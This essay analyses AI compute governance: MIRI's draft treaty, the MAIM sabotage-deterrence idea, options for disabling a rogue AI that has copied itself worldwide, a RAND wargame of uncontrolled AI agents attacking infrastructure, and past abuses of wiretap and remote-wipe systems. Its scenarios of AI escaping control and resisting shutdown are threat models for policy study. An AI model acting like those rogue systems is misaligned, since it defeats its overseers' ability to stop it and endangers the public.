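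The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP to train a model without permission. Larger runs would need approval, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. People could keep using existing models.

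Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Large data centres would be easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments would need sales records, whistleblowers and police investigations to find the smallest groups of chips.

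The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That is harder to believe now. If models can do this research, inspectors also have to monitor inference, which means finding out what people ask models to do. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive.

### Who would control the system

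An Executive Council would govern the treaty and oversee a technical body that ran the registers and inspections. The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members. Both would have to agree to its decisions, so neither could use the Council to punish another country without the other's support.

The United States and China would each still gain some power of their own. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. China could therefore hold up a French or American company's model on its own. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Under the draft, inspectors must protect secrets and may use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a third country would still have to trust two foreign governments with information about where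 its AI computing is located.

The Council's need for consensus also weakens enforcement in China and the United States, where it matters most. The treaty allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, but the Council has to approve each one, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Each would then have to rely on its own spies to find out what the other was hiding.

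### Could a Halt entrench authoritarian rule?

Critics of controls on AI computing make an argument with four steps:

1. A worldwide Halt works only if someone enforces it strictly for years.
2. Strict enforcement gives the enforcers control over a resource that businesses, hospitals and governments depend on.
3. Democratic checks are weakening, so the enforcers may escape accountability.
4. Enforcers who escape it could use their control to stay in power, perhaps permanently.

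If all four are right, a Halt could bring about one of the catastrophes that MIRI wants to prevent. Barnett and Scher call centralised control of computing a major risk for authoritarian control, and rate the risk of a harmful political lock-in under their own plan as "Mid". They give the same rating to today's light regulation, and "High" to a US government race to build superintelligence first. According to the later draft treaty, the present course carries far more authoritarian risk than a Halt. That is consistent with the equal ratings only if light regulation soon gives way to something worse, as MIRI expects.

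Much of the recent debate concerns a related proposal, Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would let AI improve gradually under a shared ceiling, whereas MIRI's proposal would stop it from improving.

Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defends Plan A's chip rules by comparing them to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. Alexander argues that AI chips should be easier to control because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries in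 regulatory burden.

This is a good answer for data centres owned by companies like Google, where monitoring can stop at the building. It works less well for MIRI's limit of 16 chips, which could affect a university department or a start-up. It also doesn't cover MIRI's research controls, under which American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Tracking even the smaller group comes much closer to a surveillance state than inspecting a factory does.

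The second step is the strongest, because Plan A would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips in registered data centres at any time, whereas no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Alexander mentions this power when he describes the rules, but his list of their restrictions on freedom includes only heavier regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware and a ban on training new open-weight models. The shutdown mechanism belongs on that list because it would give each government the power over the other's economy that European politicians feared after the June order.

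The comparison with nuclear inspections is weak here too. Inspectors can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, but an AI chip does its user's work directly, so checking how someone uses the chip can mean monitoring that person.

Democratic checks would make it hard to start such a system, but they might do less to restrain it later. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president could not impose Plan A alone. Congress controls the money, courts hear property and constitutional claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Under MIRI's draft, however, the two Council members could tighten the limits or amend the treaty without a vote by any legislature. The June order showed how an administration can use an old law in a way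 that Congress probably never expected. In China, the ruling party faces no competitive elections or independent courts, so the third step holds there even if American checks stay strong.

The claim that the result would be permanent is the weakest. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and a country that left would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had no expiry date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019. Plan A's supporters put the chance that their deal would collapse or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50%, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. On that estimate, collapse is at least as big a worry as permanence. Still, if a treaty ended, each government could keep its register, its inspectors and any remote controls over chips inside its own borders.

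### Would doing nothing be safer?

MIRI and Alexander reply that AI can concentrate power even without regulation. Scher and colleagues argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would decide how to use it. Alexander expects that the winner of an unrestricted race could take over a large share of the world's paid work, and that its government would then merge with it, seize it or lose a struggle against it.

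Plan A is meant to prevent this by spreading the technology. Developers would have to publish their research, and smaller powers would receive a share of computing power. The plan's forecast for 2035 is about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and skip the rules that spread power. A defence of the plan quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes its international arrangements as "relatively structureless", with countries handling problems case by case. This lack of structure is a serious gap because the plan gives two governments a shutdown switch.

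MIRI's proposed treaty would do less to spread power. It would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but the United States and China would stay in charge of the limits on AI development.

Alexander also argues that people already accept more surveillance than Plan A would add. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify their physical security. OpenAI banned a user's account over violent posts months before he killed eight people in Canada in February, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to warn the authorities. Plan A would improve privacy by banning companies from keeping consumers' conversations, although a government could drop this part of the plan too. Existing surveillance also shouldn't reduce concern about a chip register, which would reveal more when combined with bank records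 and chat logs.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive. Someone who expects one company to control it within a few years has good reason to accept a risky treaty, but for someone who doubts this, the treaty would mean accepting new government powers to prevent a danger that may not exist.

### How monitoring could reach smaller machines

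The promise to limit controls to data centres is hard to keep because developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from training a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. After *t* years at this rate, the same capability would take

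computation needed = 10^24 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP.

The next table applies this to the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. The last two columns show how many H100s could finish the job in two years and what they would cost at 2025 prices.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s for a two-year run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 | $167,000 |
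| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 | $56,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 | $19,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 | $6,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 0.07 | $2,100 |

After two and a half years, a single H100 would be enough for the run. After a little over four years, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty would let anyone do it without permission. By the fifth year, the run would need 7% of an H100's computing speed, which a good gaming graphics card already has, though with less memory. Alexander says chip prices for the same computing power fall by 30% a year. If that also continued, the cost in the last row would be about $350.

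Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, to keep the same capability out of reach, the Council would have to keep lowering both limits until they covered ordinary computers. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt these machines, but would consider limits on sales and compulsory monitoring of some hardware if dangerous models had already spread or training one took very little computing.

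The table is simplified. Many small machines work together inefficiently, and a model may not fit in a graphics card's memory. Scher and colleagues also set the 10^24 FLOP limit below the level they expected to be dangerous. If the danger started at 10^26 FLOP, everything in the table would happen about four years later. But progress can come in sudden jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

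Alexander's reassurance about phones and laptops mostly leaves out this trend. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. He worries about people buying many more devices, but reducing the computing each model needs would have the same effect. At MIRI's rate, training the same model five years later would take only about one in every 2,400 to 4,900 devices. Plan A's requirement to publish research could speed this up by giving everyone the more efficient methods. But Plan A would also let the best models keep improving, so defenders would have much stronger AI than anyone training an old model at home.

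MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban slowed progress so that the computing needed halved only every three years, one H100 would be enough after 12 years instead of two and a half. That would delay the need to monitor home computers, but governments would have to monitor researchers to enforce the ban. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for tracking researchers as ready and that for controlling consumer computers as far from ready, so governments would probably start by monitoring researchers.

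### Treaty terms that could limit the spread

MIRI's draft treaty makes it fairly easy to extend monitoring. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, and the Council could then make the change permanent. A review conference would meet every three years, but the treaty would continue whatever the conference concluded.

A better treaty would exempt machines below a set size, such as one H100, and let countries lower that threshold only if each national legislature agreed. For machines above the threshold, the treaty could require the technical body to publish evidence that models trained on them were dangerous before extending the rules to them. The draft already lets the body test new models, so it could gather this evidence. Requiring more than two states to approve a change would also help.

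The treaty could also ban governments from using the registers for policing, taxes or trade disputes, and give the United States and China only the information they need to check compliance. It could expire every few years unless legislatures renewed it, and require governments to delete the registers and remove the remote controls when it ended. Inspectors could verify that a control had been removed, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of a register.

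If small machines became dangerous, governments could regulate manufacturers before regulating owners. Alexander suggests taxing consumer devices or redesigning their chips so that they cannot train AI. A tax would not require inspecting homes. The redesign is more doubtful, because graphics and AI rely on much of the same arithmetic. A chip that blocked only AI training might have to monitor what its owner was running, which would also be surveillance.

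As long as training keeps getting more efficient, a treaty cannot permanently exempt machines below a minimum size from monitoring and also keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands. With a minimum of one H100, the capability in the table would stay out of reach for two and a half years at the current rate of improvement, or 12 years if a research ban worked as well as in the example above. Governments could use that time to learn how to control such models or defend against them. If they failed, they would have to choose between letting people train the models at home and monitoring home computers.

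## Disabling AI by force: sabotage, electromagnetic pulse and internet shutdown

A missile or a computer virus is a weapon even if its owner intends to use it only against a dangerous AI system, whereas a chip licence or a court order becomes one only when someone misuses it. Governments might turn to weapons like missiles and viruses if a rival refused to sign a treaty like MIRI's, or if an AI system had already spread too widely for any company or data centre operator to stop it.

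### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can keep one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that gets too close. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

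Suppose the United States gathers its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. China has a reason to stop the project, because it would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded under American control, and in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control. China probably could stop it. A huge data centre is visible from space, depends on cooling and power, and employs people whom a foreign agency can blackmail. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. American leaders who expect such sabotage have little reason to start the project.

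Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists and needs no treaty. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. spying on an AI developer's messages, buildings and staff devices;
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or making training go subtly wrong;
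3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, such as attacking many data centres at once or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, and want states to get better at cyberattacks so that nobody has to bomb anything.

The first two steps also bring a large commercial benefit. A spy who reads a company's internal messages to judge whether its project is dangerous also learns its trade secrets, and a saboteur who steals the weights gets a working copy of the rival's best model. A government could take both steps for commercial reasons and, if the victim found out, claim they were meant as deterrence.

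Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They say each side should make clear which actions it might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which the threat of sabotage might not deter. Rivals would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from a consumer chatbot service, and AI systems might one day carry them out and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. The most cooperative measure they propose is an off-switch that several states would control jointly.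 The standoff is meant to give states time to put measures like these in place, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades.

### Who decides that a project is too dangerous?

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what prompts a state to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before its rival finishes, based on a forecast of what the rival's software will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The decision to strike therefore depends on the belief of a state that may gain a great deal from the project's failure.

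Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But a laboratory can reach that point gradually, and the change happens in software, which satellites can't photograph. A state may therefore act too late if it waits until it is sure, or destroy something harmless if it acts early. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining escalation thresholds is a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean solution. This leaves a gap in their plan, because a company cannot stay below a threshold that nobody has defined.

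A vague threshold also gives governments a pretext for sabotage. A government that wanted to hold back a competitor's economy could wreck the competitor's largest data centre and claim that the training run inside had become too dangerous, and the attack might well destroy the evidence. Inspections are the plan's best safeguard against this, because a government would struggle to justify an attack after a clean inspection report. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections partly by threatening sabotage. The state more capable of sabotage could then inspect the weaker state's laboratories while facing much less pressure to open its own.

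The risk of escalation is harder to judge. Covert sabotage can avoid escalation, because a government won't retaliate for an attack it doesn't know about. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage harder to detect, but a government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Openly disabling a big cloud data centre could look like the start of a war, because these centres often serve armed forces as well as civilians. An agreed ladder of escalation would help only if the victim believed that the attacker meant to stop at the step it had reached.

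By contrast, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose making its AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

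Protecting data centers against attack is difficult to combine with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a rival cannot credibly threaten infrastructure that would survive an attack. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is close will want the largest training sites to stay vulnerable. For everyone else, I think protection is the better policy, since the same buildings may hold hospital and bank records.

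### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supplies, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services that people lost.

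Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV reported that one of the five belonged to a bank in Tehran.

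Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July and gave more than one reason. Egypt Independent reports that Iran cited Amazon's cloud work for US military intelligence. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from Russian state media, relays a statement that the attack was a response to US strikes on the construction site of an Iranian nuclear power plant. Both reasons may be sincere, but they differ on whether the data centre was hit as a military target or as something valuable to strike in retaliation.

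The military reason has some basis. Amazon has a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme, and the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud. The military has not disclosed whether the March strikes affected its operations. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" Most of the damage that outsiders can confirm was to civilian services.

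The effects lasted much longer than the fires. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. Insurance for data centres became more expensive and harder to get. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of a vast planned complex in the UAE (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*), though the delay may have other causes.

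The war supports one part of the case for MAIM, because it showed that a state can put an expensive data centre out of action with cheap drones. It did not test whether the threat of an attack deters anyone from building dangerous AI, because Iran was not trying to stop a training run and the war had already begun. The customers' recovery suggests that bombing a data centre is a poor way to stop a finished model, since its owner can restart it wherever there is a copy and enough chips. A large training run would be harder to move.

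The fighting may also have made MAIM harder to maintain. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Building underground is a sensible precaution against drones, but a nervous rival could see it as an attempt to build superintelligence where it would be hard to attack.

### Three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do afterwards. He assumes that an AI system has copied itself around the world, that it threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and that there is no time to negotiate with other countries. He is skeptical of all three options he examines.

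The most violent is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground releases a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. To give a sense of the global scale, he assumes that each detonation covers about 100,000 square kilometres and that the target is a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

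detonations needed = 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.

On the same assumptions, covering all of the world's land would take 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

Even on that scale, an electromagnetic pulse might not work. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, large data centres may be especially well shielded, and Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. It might well damage the electricity grid more than the computers. People could then lose the power, telephones and machines they needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups or kept operating through shielded robots.

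An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting the exchanges and undersea cables that carry it. The internet has few central points of failure, with more than 1,000 active exchanges and over 600 undersea cables in service or planned. The US government would have to take control of many organisations at once, a lot of them abroad.

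A capable AI might also need much less of the internet than people do. The address system, for example, exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers, but software can use the numbers directly. Vermeer concludes that even disrupting every exchange would probably slow traffic but not stop it. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces would lose connections they depend on. The AI would still be on every machine it had reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

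The third option is to release software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer agent, would find and delete the AI's copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be impossible to control, while a strictly limited one might lose. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to find its own computing power.

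Ideally, the vermin would have their own off-switch. Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. But without one, the vermin could keep clogging a hospital's computers long after the AI was gone.

Most of these options are also very imprecise. A pulse affects all electronics beneath it, a shutdown affects everyone online, and vermin would occupy any machine they could enter. The hunter could be more precise, but only by breaking into computers all over the world and examining what was running on them, which would make it a powerful surveillance tool. Vermeer thinks authorities who can identify specific targets would probably do better with narrower measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres.

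### When a rescue looks like an attack

A government that used nuclear weapons in this way to save everyone would have trouble proving its intent. Vermeer warns that such use would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" unless other countries had credible signals of what was intended, and that even partner nations might respond in kind. Another government could see the missiles on radar without knowing why they were launched. It might never have heard of the rogue AI, or might take it for a cover story.

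The less destructive options can also look like attacks. An internet shutdown could be mistaken for the start of an invasion, since cutting an enemy's communications is a sensible first step in one. If an American hunter program broke into a Chinese power company, the engineers there would correctly call it a cyberattack, whatever its purpose.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explored how people might react to an attack when they don't know who is behind it. They ran RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack from an unknown source had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.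 In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had started taking over factories.

What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
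| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action.

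The exercise cannot predict what a real government would do. Current or former US officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. But the result is believable, because the players were choosing between war and cooperation on the same facts. Chinese officials who found an American hunter program in their networks would face the same choice, with less reason to believe the innocent explanation.

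The players thought it made sense, whoever was to blame, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A country can do all of this on its own territory, where other governments are much less likely to mistake it for an attack on them.

Even these measures would require more monitoring. Players wanted to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use in the United States, and to be able to work with the companies behind them, so that they could shut down only the riskiest machines. In two runs they discussed the security and civil rights concerns that would arise if many networked products had shutdown switches. A government with a list of these machines and a way to stop them could also immobilise the vehicles of people travelling to a protest.

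### Does preparing for a rescue create a standing weapon?

The danger added by preparing to disable AI by force depends on what has to exist before the emergency. A written plan for using electromagnetic pulses would add little, because the warheads already exist, although it might give a leader one more reason to use them. New warheads designed for the purpose would add more, because other nuclear powers would have good reason to doubt that a rogue AI was the only target.

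Hunter software is the clearest case of a standing weapon. Vermeer's minimum requirements include advanced hacking ability, so a working program would be a cyberweapon. Even if nobody stole it, its owner could use it against a rival's AI that was still under its operators' control. A government could limit the danger by researching the components without assembling them, but it would then lose time in an emergency that might be over in days.

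MAIM's sabotage tools have a similar problem. To make its threat believable, a state needs to find ways into its rivals' data centres beforehand, and it could use the same access at the start of an ordinary war. A victim that discovered the access could not tell which use the intruder intended.

There is mostly no quick way to disconnect the internet yet. Vermeer notes that physically disconnecting it at speed would require significant rebuilding, which I think is a good reason not to build such a switch. Governments already cut off national internet access for political reasons, and they could use a faster switch at every election. It would also be strange to build something so expensive when the AI it targets might get around it.

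Doing nothing also carries risks. The RAND players concluded that the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out. Officials who improvise are more likely to take drastic action without having told anyone else what it means.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. In an AI emergency, governments could give similar notice, identifying the system that had escaped, the action they planned and when it would end.

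But a warning helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who thought they might be seeing an American missile. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

An AI emergency would make this harder. The rogue AI might delay the warning or forge one. A hostile government could send a false alarm to persuade its rival to disconnect its networks just before an attack. States would therefore need a channel that doesn't depend on the internet and an agreement about what counts as proof. For instance, they could let each other's specialists examine a captured copy of the rogue system. The RAND players wanted their own government to be able to do such analysis quickly, and doing it jointly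 would help answer the question their decisions depended on.

Joint planning could prevent much of the confusion because no one would need to cross a border. Vermeer argues that governments that had coordinated before a crisis could respond locally, regionally and nationally instead of relying on one country to take drastic global action. Each government could agree to isolate infected data centres and networks on its own territory once a quorum of states had accepted the evidence. The joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues mention could follow the same rule and shut down only sites that its members had listed in advance.

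Such a plan would still have to deal with a country that refused to act or could not find the AI on its own soil. The other governments could first offer technical help, then cut their own network links to that country. Disconnecting it would hurt its people, and its leaders might suspect a blockade. But the other governments could do this from their own side of the border, without breaking into anything or launching a missile, and could reverse it within hours.

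## Earlier remote-control and wiretapping systems that were turned to other uses

Most proposals for shutting down AI have not been implemented, and the few real cases date from the past two years. Phone networks, office computers, trains and national internet connections have had means of surveillance or shutdown for longer. In each case, someone has used these capabilities, or is accused of using them, for a purpose that the system's users had not agreed to.

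### Phone taps in Greece

When Greek police want to tap a phone, they get a warrant and take it to the phone company. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains how this worked on the Ericsson switches that connected calls for Vodafone Greece. A tapping program inside the switch copied the conversation and sent the copy to a police line. A separate management program, which Ericsson sold as an option, listed the taps that staff had requested. An auditor could compare that list with the taps that were running, and a tap without a matching request was probably illegal.

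A software upgrade in early 2003 installed the wiretapping program at Vodafone even though the company had not bought that option. Vodafone did not use the program and had no tool for auditing it.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed their own code in three of the switches. The code started taps directly and sent copies of the calls to mobile phones the intruders controlled. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

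In January 2005 the intruders updated their code and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and after five weeks Ericsson reported the hidden program. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing records. Vodafone later wiped other logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books when their retention period ended.

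By July 2007 nobody had identified the intruders. Suspicion had fallen on people at Vodafone, on a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson, and on US intelligence agencies, all without proof. The intruders may therefore have had inside help.

The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, and the company bought the management program. Having it earlier might not have helped, because the intruders' code kept its taps off the list an auditor would have checked. Ericsson found the code by examining copies of memory that the switches routinely made. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, saw the case as evidence that built-in interception functions invite abuse. Another security researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure.

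### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap systems

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required US phone companies to be able to carry out lawful taps. The Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) describes the law's main safeguard: a tap needs a court order or other legal authority, and a phone company employee has to activate it. This stops the police from tapping a phone on their own, but it does little against an intruder who is already inside the network.

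In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into US phone and internet companies. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine, including Verizon and AT&T. The FBI and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that police had requested under court orders.

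Early press coverage concentrated on the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers may have had access to them for months. Officials later told reporters that this emphasis was wrong and that the wiretap system was "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* still said only that the hackers "may have targeted" such systems.

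According to the FCC, the Chinese hackers got in through publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The evidence supports the claim that they could take information about police surveillance once they were inside, but not the popular claim that a back door built for the police let them in.

That information is valuable because it can show whom the United States is watching. A spy who learns that the FBI is monitoring his number can warn his contacts. In February 2026 the FBI discovered a separate breach, of a system that records whom its targets call. The breach exposed the targets' phone numbers, according to *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), but its publisher, Nextgov/FCW, could not confirm reports of a Chinese link. An agency that kept a list of suspicious AI users, in case it had to cut them off, would have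 to keep the list secret for a similar reason.

The reforms that followed were weak. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 law required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. A new FCC majority withdrew the ruling in November, calling it unlawful and ineffective, and relied instead on voluntary improvements such as fixing known flaws faster.

Gallagher also reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, and that CISA kept the study from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. That may be optimistic, because two former officials said the hackers did not get in through one of the main weaknesses the study identified. The secrecy still matters for AI because CISA would carry out shutdown orders under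 the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The wipe command at Stryker

Large companies use software to manage their employees' computers and phones from one place. Technicians can install updates, enforce security settings and erase lost laptops. On 11 March 2026, hackers appear to have used the erase function of such software against Stryker, a medical equipment company based in Michigan.

A week later, CISA (2026) confirmed that an attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft systems, but did not describe the method in detail. It also warned other organisations about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers seemed to have used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to send a "remote wipe" command to every connected device.

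SOCRadar, a security company, relays a report that attackers wiped nearly 80,000 Stryker devices in three hours. They reportedly took over one administrator's account and then created a new one with very broad powers. Stryker has not confirmed this whole sequence. The attackers, a group called Handala, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*), but they had reason to exaggerate.

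The attack was visible without an investigation because the group's logo appeared on employees' login pages. Some employees reportedly lost the contents of personal phones they used for work email. Paganini (2026) reports in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that Stryker's medical devices remained safe to use.

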